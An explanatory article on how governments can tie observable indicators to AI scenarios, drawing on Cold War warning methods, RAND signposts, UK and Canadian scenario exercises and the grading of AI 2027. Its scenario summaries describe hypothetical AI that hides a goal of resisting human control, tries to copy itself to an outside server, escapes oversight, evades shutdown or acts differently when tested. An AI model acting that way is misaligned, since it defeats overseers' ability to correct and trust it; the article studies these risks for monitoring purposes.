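# Scenario-linked indicator sets for government monitoring of advanced AI

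## What it means to tie indicators to a scenario

A scenario-linked indicator set is a list of observable signs that its drafters would expect to see if artificial intelligence (AI) were developing in one particular way. Governments have an interest in such lists because they must decide on AI-related laws, budgets, defence and diplomacy without knowing how fast the technology will advance or whether people will keep control of it. They can describe several possible futures, work out what officials would see in the early months of each, and then look for those signs.

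A *scenario* is a path that AI development might take, which its writers describe as an aid to planning and not as a prediction. Four scenarios matter most for government monitoring. In a rapid capability jump, AI systems go from roughly their present abilities to far greater ones within months, faster than institutions built for gradual change can adapt. In the automation of AI research, AI systems do a growing share of the research and development that produces new AI systems. Researchers have proposed fourteen metrics for this process. In a loss of control, people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. In a state sprint, a government leads or directs a crash effort to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals do. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

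These scenarios overlap. A state sprint might lead to automated research, which is one route to a rapid jump. So it is usually more useful to compare a scenario with its absence (a rapid jump with steady progress, for example) than to treat the four as mutually exclusive.

### The basic terms

An *indicator* is something drafters define in advance and expect to see if a scenario is under way. An *indication* is documented evidence that the indicator has appeared. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) pairs indicators with the question "What should we watch for?" and indications with "What are we seeing happen?" During the Cold War, American analysts kept a list of things the Soviet Union might do before a war, including active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or surface ships. Reconnaissance stayed on the list as an indicator whether or not anyone had seen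 it. When a Soviet Tu-95 flew over the American aircraft carrier Constellation, the analysts had an indication (Ramsey and Boerner, *A Study in Indications Methodology*).

Grabo (2002) observed in *Anticipating Surprise* that many non-specialists confuse an indicator, which is a step expected in advance, with an indication, which is evidence that the step is being taken. The distinction matters because an indicator list is valuable mostly because it can turn out to be wrong, and a list written after the event can always be made to fit.

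Many indicators come in degrees, so each of these needs a *threshold*, the level at which observers agree to count it as having appeared. For example, an AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. "Time horizons are growing" is a poor indicator because observers can decide later how much growth counts. "A time horizon of one month at 50% success" at least describes something that either happens or doesn't. Agreeing on a threshold is hard. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a meeting where military officers each named a sign of impending war that they thought unmistakable. Their colleagues contested every one, and after more than 90 minutes the officers were further apart than when they began. Some drafters also summarize all the observed signs on a published scale, where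 each step is a *warning level*.

*Lead time* is the interval between a sign becoming visible and the last moment when acting on it would help. It depends on the response as much as on the sign. Six months is plenty of time to convene ministers but probably far too little to build a public laboratory that can test advanced AI systems.

### War indicators

Indicator lists grew out of the fear of surprise attack. Grabo, a US government analyst from 1942 to 1980, dated the first lists to about 1948, when American intelligence agencies began to write down what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war. A National Indications Center, which The Steady State's *Indicators In Intelligence Analysis* dates to 1954, later kept a common list. The lists grew long because drafters split general items into specific steps, so one line on mobilising manpower might become a dozen.

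Grabo named three kinds of knowledge that drafters use. The first is logic and long precedent, which show that any attacker must supply its forces, alert or move them, and give the order. The second is the adversary's own doctrine. The third is what the adversary did in a recent war or crisis, which she thought theory could not replace. Analysts refined a number of their lists after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Drafters of AI indicators can reason about what a developer would need, and they know a good deal about how AI companies work, but they have no past case of a rapid jump or a full loss of control. Cold War analysts had a similar gap. In *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, Patton conceded in 1959 that his colleagues had no satisfactory list for Soviet missiles, and he expected to get one only after the United States had more experience with its own missiles.

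Patton also described an attempt to sort indicators by time, in four stages that ran from long-range preparations to steps just before an attack. The stage of the latest sign was meant to show how close war was. By the time Grabo wrote, in the early 1970s, most lists had dropped the long-term and short-term labels, and her reasons also apply to AI. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7–8 May, then waited for more than three months. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army completed all its preparations in a few days. She also noted that signs may thin out in the last days or weeks before an attack, which may lead a reader of daily reports to think the danger is passing. A set that labels some AI signs "early" and others "late" could likewise mislead readers about how close the scenario is.

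She cautioned that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a comprehensive list, and that the best collectors will see a smaller fraction still. "The mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning," she wrote. She thought drafting a list might be the most useful part, since it forces analysts to work through in detail what an adversary would have to do.

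### Signposts and the plans they belong to

The second source of the method is assumption-based planning, which Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed at the research institute RAND for the US Army (*Assumption-Based Planning*, 1993). The Cold War was ending, and planning for one most likely future had stopped making sense. Assumption-based planning starts from an organisation's existing plan. Planners identify the plan's assumptions and ask which could fail within the planning period. They then define signposts. They also choose shaping actions, to influence whether an assumption fails, and hedging actions, to prepare the organisation in case it does.

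They define a *signpost* as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of a dinner planned outdoors, where a morning forecast of evening rain shows that the assumption of good weather may fail. Writers on AI use the word more broadly, for events that show one scenario becoming more likely. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) applies it to the whole crisis in a RAND exercise, which begins with intelligence reports of a US$200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months.

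Dewar and colleagues illustrate the method with the strategist Peter Schwartz's story about the oil company Shell. Shell was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. Prices depended in part on an informal European agreement to leave no more than 35% of the gas and oil market open to the Soviet Union. Shell's planners therefore wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union opened up and the limit was dropped. They also identified people likely to lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Agenbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Agenbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The story is very neat, and Dewar and colleagues could only presume that Shell acted on it. But unlike the war lists, it ties the signs to a decision, since the planners watched Soviet personnel choices because a particular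 investment depended on them. A government has little reason to pay for monitoring a sign that would not change anyone's plans, even if the sign is interesting.

Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine, and they found ambiguity the harder problem. One Army scenario had the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman, and they concluded that even UN intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would not prove that this had happened. Planners have to judge what mix of supporting and opposing instances is enough. Technological signposts were easier, because tests of a new weapon are visible and the time from test to deployment is roughly known. If that carries over, a jump in measured AI capability should be easier to mark with signposts than a government's decision to sprint. To ensure that signposts are genuine, they prefer ones that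 are hard to fake, which is sensible for AI because companies have reasons both to boast about their systems and to keep quiet about them.

They also turned lead time into a short procedure. Planners first ask whether there will be any warning that an assumption is failing. If so, they ask whether it will come early enough for the response to take effect, in which case the response can wait for the warning. If no warning is likely, they ask whether the response would still work after the assumption has failed. If the answer to either follow-up question is no, planners should consider acting now. For example, if a law on AI incidents takes two years to pass and the best available sign would come six months before the law was needed, planners would have to start on the law before that sign appeared.

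### Diagnostic value

A sign can be clear, genuine and early and still fail to show which scenario is unfolding. A sign's *diagnostic value* is how much more likely it is under one scenario than under the others. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a procedure for intelligence analysts, has them list hypotheses across the top of a matrix and evidence down the side, to find the evidence that distinguishes one hypothesis from another.

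Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the idea exact. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × (chance of the sign under the scenario ÷ chance of the sign under the rival)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an official puts the chance of a rapid jump at 20% and the chance of steady progress at 80%, or odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that the length of the longest task AI systems can complete has quadrupled in half a year. She thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if a jump was under way and a 30% chance if progress was steady. The first probability is twice the second, so the odds double to 2 to 4, and the chance of a jump rises to 33%.

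Suppose she learns instead that AI companies have increased their spending on data centres. She would expect this with probability 0.9 under a jump and 0.8 under steady progress. The ratio is 1.125, so the odds become 1.125 to 4 and the chance of a jump rises from 20% to 22%. The spending news is more likely under a jump than the task-length news is (0.9 against 0.6), but it barely changes her estimate because it is almost as likely under steady progress. Six signs this weak, all independent, would move her estimate about as far as the task-length sign does alone. Real signs of this sort, such as spending, hiring and chip orders, tend to rise together, so six of them would be weaker evidence than six independent signs.

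If spending did *not* rise, the relevant probabilities would be 0.1 and 0.2, and the chance of a jump would fall to 11%. When a sign almost has to occur under a scenario, its absence can be good evidence against the scenario, even though its appearance is weak evidence for it. The more loosely drafters define an indicator, the less anyone can conclude when nothing on the list appears. Patton defined an indicator as an action the Soviets *must* take before they were ready for war, Grabo as a step an adversary "should or may" take, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues as a behaviour that *could* signal progress toward a loss of control.

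The ratio also does not depend on the starting odds. A sceptic who began at 5% would move to about 10% on the task-length news. He and the official would still disagree about the danger, but they could agree on how strongly the sign counts as evidence, and therefore on whether to watch for it.

Estimating the probabilities is harder. Ramsey and Boerner made an early attempt at the National Indications Center, whose list then had 123 indicators. Five people with warning experience rated a sample of 28 against seven kinds of hostile action, from surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent, on a scale from −2 to +2. They agreed closely on many indicators and hardly at all on others. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the hypotheses and shrank once the raters had agreed on what the words meant, which is a reason to write a scenario precisely before attaching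 indicators to it. The ratings for limited war and guerrilla war were so similar that the indicators could barely distinguish between them. The experiment also left out how likely anyone was to detect each indicator, a large omission when much of the evidence is secret.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A *false alarm* occurs when a sign appears but the scenario is not under way. A *missed warning* occurs when the scenario is under way but nobody raises the alarm, because the sign did not appear or nobody recognised it. In the invented example, suppose the official raises the alarm whenever the task-length sign appears. Across 100 possible futures, 20 contain a jump, of which she catches 12 and misses 8. The other 80 contain steady progress, and she raises false alarms in 24 of them. With a stricter threshold, the sign might appear in 30% of the futures with a jump and 5% of those with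 steady progress. She would then raise only 4 false alarms, and 60% of her alarms would be right, but she would catch only 6 jumps and miss 14. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Many false alarms are tolerable if the response is to ask a company for more data, but not if it is to pass an emergency law.

In practice, analysts do not weigh the two errors evenly. A CIA paper on anticipating surprise says they hold back partly for fear of crying wolf, being wrong, upsetting the group's consensus or annoying superiors. Other warnings fail because nobody notices the signs. According to CIA's *Indication and Warning*, there were ample indicators before the American ship Mayaguez was seized in 1975, but the warning analysts covered too much ground to recognise them, and the specialists who might have done so became involved too late. Grabo describes analysts who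 used indicators correctly to forecast the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed, but almost no one believed them. That is hard to call simply a success or a failure, and Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues against sorting warnings into only those two categories. Wirtz blames part of the disappointment with warning on its audience, which has come to expect predictions of specific events from a method that can only show a danger becoming more likely.

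### Five questions for any indicator set

1. Who drafted it? A government, a company and an independent research group have different access and different reasons to worry or reassure.
2. What does it watch? Some sets follow the behaviour of AI systems, and others follow money, staff, laws or the conduct of states.
3. What threshold does it use? Without one, people will argue about whether a sign has appeared at the moment when they need to act on it.
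4. Who can see the data? Some signs are public. Others reach a government only through *confidential reporting*, in which a developer gives data to officials or an auditor and not to the public, or through an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access to its systems and records.
5. How do its keepers renew it? Patton was already warning in 1959 that indicator lists quite often become obsolete quickly, and his subject was the Soviet armed forces, which changed a good deal more slowly than AI does.

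## Scenario exercises by governments: the United Kingdom and Canada

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) as the British government's second set of scenarios for the future of AI. It describes five futures in some detail but doesn't list indicators, so officials must work out for themselves what to measure to tell which future they are heading for. The office's first set, from 2023, helps explain why there is no list.

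### The first British set

The office wrote that set quickly, for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. A short version appeared that October in its paper *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. The government uses "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose systems. The full version, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), came out only in April 2025. The drafters consulted more than 70 experts and looked for factors that were both important and uncertain. They grouped 27 candidate factors into five "critical uncertainties": capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and the geopolitical context. From these they built five scenarios for 2030.

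- In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, open-source developers combine existing tools into highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s. Some users make scientific discoveries with them and others attack infrastructure. By 2030 intelligence services are learning of terrorists who want to use them to make biological weapons.
- In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, large technology companies sell capable but fairly narrow systems to businesses. The systems mostly do what their operators expect, but unemployment rises and the public turns against them.
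- In *AI "Wild West"*, companies, open-source developers and authoritarian states all run moderately capable systems. The authorities cannot keep up with the fraud, voice cloning and espionage.
- In *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge*, a company launches a system that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system passes the agreed checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.
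- In *AI Disappoints*, progress is slow, investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing, and most people feel indifferent.

The drafters included no new UK policy in any of these scenarios so that officials could test policies against them. They also left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action. Leaving out new policy is sensible for testing but makes the scenarios harder to use for monitoring. If officials act and an expected sign then fails to appear, they cannot easily tell whether their policy prevented the scenario or it was never going to happen.

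### How the office chose five futures

The Government Office for Science used *morphological analysis*, a method for listing the possible combinations of several uncertain factors and discarding those that make no sense. Analysts first list the parameters, here the five critical uncertainties, and then the values each might take. The office used two extremes for each parameter, such as access controlled by big technology companies and open access for everyone, and conceded that this was unrealistically binary. Five parameters with two values each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

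Next, analysts check whether each pair of values could hold in the same world. Each pair they reject rules out 8 of the 32 combinations, since the other three parameters can still take two values each. Checking pairs saves a lot of work when parameters have more values. With five values each, there would be 3,125 combinations but only 250 pairs. The office's checks left 13 combinations, and a vote by experts helped choose five that were diverse and interesting enough to write up.

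The result is close to a table, with a row for each scenario and a column for each parameter. Parameters that differ between scenarios are the ones with diagnostic value as indicators. But the experts did not vote on which combinations of parameter values were likely, and eight consistent combinations were not developed into scenarios. The world could be heading for one of those eight, which is a reason to monitor the parameters themselves as well as the five narratives.

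### The 2026 edition

For the new edition, the office worked with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It kept the method and rewrote the evidence. It also made job losses and AI use separate uncertainties, for a total of six, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each. A higher security score means safer systems, and a higher distribution score means more companies and countries compete at the frontier.

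| Scenario | Nearest 2023 scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
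| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data run short. AI writes nearly all code but still struggles with open-ended work, and organisations limit what it may do alone. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. Criminals and hostile states benefit, and operators occasionally lose control of a system.

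In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of the tasks of a remote worker, but people keep a role in most decisions and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, two American companies dominate, and unemployment is at recession levels. In Take-Off, automated AI research speeds up progress so much that from 2029 AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task. The leading system has acquired a hidden goal of resisting human control, and its overseers dismiss the warnings because the United States is racing China.

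Take-Off absorbed the themes of *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, which is no longer a separate scenario, so Take-Off scores 1 for security where *Knife Edge* had scored 4. The successor to the "Wild West" fell from 3 to 1 on capability because it now represents a slowdown. In the 2023 scenario *AI Disappoints*, the office imagined a 2030 in which AI struggled with complex multi-step reasoning and usually needed close supervision. By June 2026 the office was describing current systems as highly autonomous and better than experts in some fields. Events had ruled out much of the scenario in under three years, but its first readers had no agreed point at which to drop it.

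The scores cannot fill this gap, because even a 1 on capability stands for systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The present falls below the scale, so nobody can plot its movement toward one scenario or another. The scores are also not very stable. Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution in its narrative but 2 in the office's list of changes.

The Government Office for Science says that officials can use the scenarios to "provide early warnings". Its guidance gives six prompts, one of which asks how readers would know which future they were moving toward and what they would need to measure and monitor. It then explains three exercises: working backwards from a preferred future, testing a policy against all five scenarios, and asking how a shock would change things. It also describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios. The department reinterpreted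 the uncertainties for the health system, extended three of the narratives and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others, but did not include a step for choosing what to monitor.

In its technical annex, the office lists the conditions its high-adoption scenarios require, which is the closest it comes to a set of signposts. Investment in computing must keep growing, training must keep getting more efficient, AI must become much cheaper than a person doing the same job, and the UK must keep its access to foreign models. Dewar and colleagues wanted planners to look for assumptions like these, which could visibly fail. The office recommends tracking the trends behind the technical assumptions, but it does not say at what level any of the four would count as having failed.

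### The reasons on offer

The office comes close to explaining why it left indicators out in both editions, but never does so explicitly. In 2026 it says it describes outcomes in 2030 because advances in particular models would soon be out of date. It puts the likelihood of each scenario out of scope and argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, does not go away when people collect more data or calculate probabilities.

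The concern that indicators will become dated is a good argument against thresholds on particular tests, which AI systems can outgrow within a year or two, but a weak one against tracking employment or the delay before companies release their best systems. The point about likelihood doesn't rule out indicators either, because how well an indicator distinguishes between scenarios doesn't depend on how likely those scenarios are.

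*Future Risks of Frontier AI* gives stronger reasons. The office wrote that people without access to models during development find it hard to monitor them. It also blamed the pace of change, secrecy about training data, poor evaluation tools and disagreement among experts about how to measure progress. The experts broadly agreed on which abilities would be most dangerous, such as evading shutdown, but there were no universally agreed measures of them. The office treated this as a problem to solve, and thought better metrics could help governments monitor worrying developments.

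### From Take-Off to a watch list

Before officials can use a narrative, someone has to supply an observable (something a person can see or measure), a threshold, a data source, and an owner (a team that has to check and report). Time horizons show how much work it takes to set the threshold.

In the Take-Off scenario, AI systems pursue goals over any length of time. The obvious indicator is the time horizon that METR, a research organisation, measures on software tasks. The Government Office for Science reports that this figure, at a success rate of about 50%, rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling about every three months. The same publication also cites research from 2025 that gives a doubling time of about seven months. The office does not say which rate would count as continued progress and which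 as take-off.

Officials could take a seven-month doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete to mean continuation, and a three-month doubling time to mean take-off. The office expects AI to complete tasks of a month or longer in its two middle scenarios. A working month is about 160 hours, a little under four doublings from 12 hours. AI would get there in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one. Both dates fall well before 2030, so officials would learn little from this threshold about which path the world was on unless it also had a date. The office cautions that METR's figures cover structured work at partial reliability and don't show equal autonomy in other work.

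The table below sketches five entries for a Take-Off watch list. The first column comes from the office's narrative. The thresholds and owners are invented to show the form an entry would need.

| What happens in Take-Off | Observable | Threshold | Data source | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursues goals over any length of time | Time horizon at 50% success | One month, before mid-2027 | METR and government tests | AI Security Institute |
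| The public gets systems about six months behind the best | Delay between a company's first internal use and public release | Six months, at two leading companies | Confidential reports from developers | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| The US shares its best systems with close allies months late | Date on which British officials get access | Three months after American officials | The government's own records | Cabinet Office |
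| Attempts to escape oversight look like isolated incidents | Repeat of an incident that a developer had reported as fixed | One repeat within six months | Confidential reports from developers | AI Security Institute |
| Unemployment passes recession levels | Employment in jobs that people can do remotely | A fall of 5% in a year | Office for National Statistics | Treasury |

The employment entry has the best data but is probably the least useful. Mass job losses also occur in Transformation Economy, and in both scenarios they begin in 2029, when there would be little time left to respond. The access entries distinguish the scenarios better, and the government could complete one of them from its own records.

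The incident entry is the most important and the hardest to make useful. In Take-Off, the leading system conceals its goals, incidents seem isolated or spurious, and fixes seem to work. Officials in Slow Burn, one of the safer scenarios, would also see a few odd incidents and some apparently successful fixes, so this evidence does little to distinguish it from Take-Off, the most dangerous one. The only clear clue in Take-Off is a leaked memo suggesting that the system had tried to copy itself to an outside server. A better indicator might be whether anyone can still check a system's reasoning, because that ability has gone in Take-Off but has improved in Augmented Growth.

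The text already contains a few usable indicators. The office reports that downloadable models match the best private ones after about three months. In the Transformation Economy scenario the lag is around 18 months, while in Open Frontier it has narrowed significantly. The lag can therefore be tracked from a present value in a different direction for each scenario, and the research group Epoch AI already publishes the data. Business use of AI can be tracked in the same way. About one in four UK firms used AI in 2026, compared with about half in Augmented Growth. Someone would still have to decide which intermediate values should worry or reassure a minister in, say, 2028.

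### The Canadian workshop

Canada's exercise was smaller and more concerned with security. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, gathered about 30 people in Ottawa for a day. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) sets out the scenarios and findings.

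The exercise used three variables: how fast capabilities grow, how reliably people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are. For the first, it included five paths to 2030, ranging from a stall to exponential growth that ends in artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far surpasses people. The workshop then considered five scenarios.

- In *AI Stall*, systems stay at about their present level and become easier to control. Economies grow quickly, and misuse is the main danger.
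- In *Precarious Precipice*, AI is advanced but short of AGI and mostly obeys its users. The economy changes radically, and people gradually lose their say in decisions.
- In *Hypercompetition*, two or more actors have ASI that they can control, and the danger is a war fought with it.
- In *Hyperpower*, a single actor has such a system, and the danger is worldwide tyranny.
- In *Rogue ASI*, nobody can control at least one of the systems, which threatens humanity's existence.

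The main finding was that governments must prepare for the whole range of scenarios, including AGI or ASI within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's executive summary describes the implications of each scenario and a possible response, but gives no early signs. Two of the recommendations point toward such signs, though neither includes a number. One is to find thresholds, such as the percentage of tasks that organisations automate, beyond which governments may need to limit the use of AI. The other is to define capability levels above which developers would need permission to build a system.

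They also say that scientists can estimate the benefits and risks of a proposed system, but how much risk to accept is a political decision. The same distinction applies to an indicator's threshold. METR can measure a time horizon, but it is not METR's job to decide which value should send a minister to parliament.

There may be a decent argument for doing without early signs in the gravest cases. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that AGI and ASI could be as little as one to two years away, and they propose international cooperation to prevent anyone from building a rogue ASI, but treaties usually take longer than that. If no sign would come early enough for the response to work, then under the planning procedure of Dewar and colleagues, governments should consider acting now, as the workshop recommended. Signs would still help governments tell Hypercompetition from Hyperpower, because an arms-control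 agreement makes sense in the first but does little in the second.

In the Canadian exercise, Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect that even if AI had stopped improving at its 2026 level, the use of existing systems would still bring an unprecedented transformation of the world. Rapid economic change would therefore be weak evidence that AI itself was still improving.

### Scenarios with dates in them

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has also contributed to scenarios for 2030. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by independent experts, contains four of them and draws on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. The firm says the scenarios and forecasts should help decision-makers understand possible outcomes. It also cites an estimate that the complexity of the tasks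 AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Such a forecast is nearly an indicator because it has a quantity and a date, but someone still has to decide which readings would favour which of the four scenarios.

For a comparison from outside government, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It also uses morphological analysis and expert consultation, and it places the scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development in a few hands. They range from a plateau in capabilities, through corporate dominance and geopolitical competition, to a rapid take-off driven by self-improving AI. They differ from the British scenarios mainly in form, since each is a dated story with alternative endings, rather like the better-known forecast *AI 2027*.

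The Plateau scenario assumes that a shortage of good data limits progress, AI agents struggle with long tasks, organisations adopt AI slowly, and private funding for huge training facilities dries up. By early 2026, money for large data centres is already getting harder to find. By mid-2026, the largest public models have used well over 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, more than 100 times as many as GPT-4, and coding agents have become routine for software teams. By late 2026, progress has stalled further.

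A government could have checked much of this scenario against figures that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026. Outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200% in 2025, and the longest software tasks that AI could complete had reached 12 hours. These figures seriously undermine two of the scenario's four assumptions. Adoption fits the scenario better, as only a quarter of UK firms were using AI and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did so. The data shortage remains uncertain, since the office thinks that public human-written text may run out before 2030 but that other kinds of data might make up for it. The spread of coding agents doesn't help distinguish this scenario from Big AI, in which a few companies dominate, because specialised agents transform coding in both.

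Özcan and colleagues were not predicting a plateau, and one could still come later, but their dates let a reader notice within a year that events were not following the story. In the British set, the dated turning points come in 2028, when a market correction hits the AI industry in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and in 2029, when AI pulls ahead in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. An official who followed the narratives literally would have little basis for telling them apart before then, and at most two years to act on what she saw.

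## Rapid capability jumps: expert milestones and the AI 2027 scenario

Two groups outside government have gone further than the British or Canadian officials in specifying indicators for a rapid capability jump. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, then at Oxford and Cambridge, proposed asking experts which missing abilities would enable the others. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with dates and figures, and has been grading its own predictions since.

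### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses the term "canaries" for AI milestones whose arrival would warn of larger changes to come. The name comes from the birds coal miners used to detect unsafe air. The method starts from one event that people want to be warned about.

First, experts name the milestones on the way to that event. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists about the human abilities they find missing in machines, then turning each limitation into a milestone. They advise against asking machine-learning researchers what human-level AI would take, because that question lies outside the researchers' expertise. Next, the experts draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B.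 Finally, they pick out the canaries. A milestone qualifies if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is a bottleneck, the only route to some important later milestone.

They tried this on *high-level machine intelligence*, which they defined as AI that performs at the level of an average adult on the key cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts, from computer scientists to neuroscientists, about what kept machine learning from getting there. Their answers gave more than thirty milestones, from grammar to causal reasoning and conscious perception. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, so the map lacks the group deliberation that they thought gave the method its value. It has three candidate canaries:

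- *Variable binding and disentanglement* is the ability to form abstract representations and attach symbols to them, roughly as algebra does with *x*. On the map, it underpins grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- *Flexible memory* is the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it and revise it when new information arrives. A system without it could hardly reinterpret old data, learn continually, or plan where rewards come long after actions.
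- *Positing unobservables* is the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

AI systems have now clearly passed several of the thirty-odd milestones, including writing grammatical text, following the narrative of long documents, answering open-ended questions about images and reasoning mathematically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, with large gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers.

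Other milestones have not been reached. One was *metric identification*, the ability to find a suitable measure of success for a complex task. In November 2026, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *Continual learning* has not clearly been achieved either, since companies still improve their models by training new versions. There is no agreed test for conscious perception.

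The canaries are harder to judge. Nobody can say exactly when neural networks acquired variable binding, because it concerns how a system represents things internally. The map places it before grammar and mathematical reasoning, and AI systems now have both, so either they passed the canary without anyone noticing or the map's order was wrong. Flexible memory is also unclear. An AI agent can write notes to a file, search them and correct them, which meets a generous reading of the definition, but its underlying network doesn't change as it works. A milestone that people could test from outside would have been a better indicator.

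Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged most of the other weaknesses. They suggested a low bar for calling something a canary because they preferred some false alarms to missing a large change. They worried that a good map might also help researchers reach the milestones sooner. Their graph has no times on it, so it doesn't show whether a canary would be followed by a decade of gradual progress or a few months of very fast progress. For a rapid jump, that is the difference that matters, and they left it to future work.

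### How the AI Futures Project grades its own story

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, consists almost entirely of dated events. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain fully automates coding and goes on to develop superintelligence over the course of 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are worth making even if any particular one is unlikely. He said the overall timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the group began writing.

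The AI Futures Project grades the scenario by comparing each quantity in it with its real counterpart and calculating a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that real progress matches the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. The group published the first results in early 2026 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
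| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of the year | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First valuation of $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the group estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

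The 65% depends a good deal on how the grades are combined. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the group averaged categories instead of predictions and got 58–66%. Averaging the predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group's choice is sensible because computing power matters less than what companies achieve with it, but an official who had set a threshold of 70% would have needed to know which average it referred to.

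The time-horizon grade depended on which trajectory was used, because the group had published a graph with an error in it. METR's 80% time horizon was running at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected trajectory but 0.66 times the pace of the one on the graph, so the same observation was either roughly on schedule or about a third slower than predicted.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its estimate of real-world progress to 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. The new figure is not fully comparable with the earlier one because the group had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the clearest misses. The group also recorded misses that an estimate of pace can't capture. In the scenario, China centralises its AI projects in mid-2026, which had not happened as far as the group could tell. The scenario also has the public paying much more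 attention to AI than the group's chosen survey found.

### Coding uplift and revenue

By then the group had also changed what it tracked. Its forecasts centre on the *Automated Coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group had been estimating this date from time horizons, but found two problems with this method. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the trend in time horizons will curve upward, and that alone can shift the estimated date a long way.

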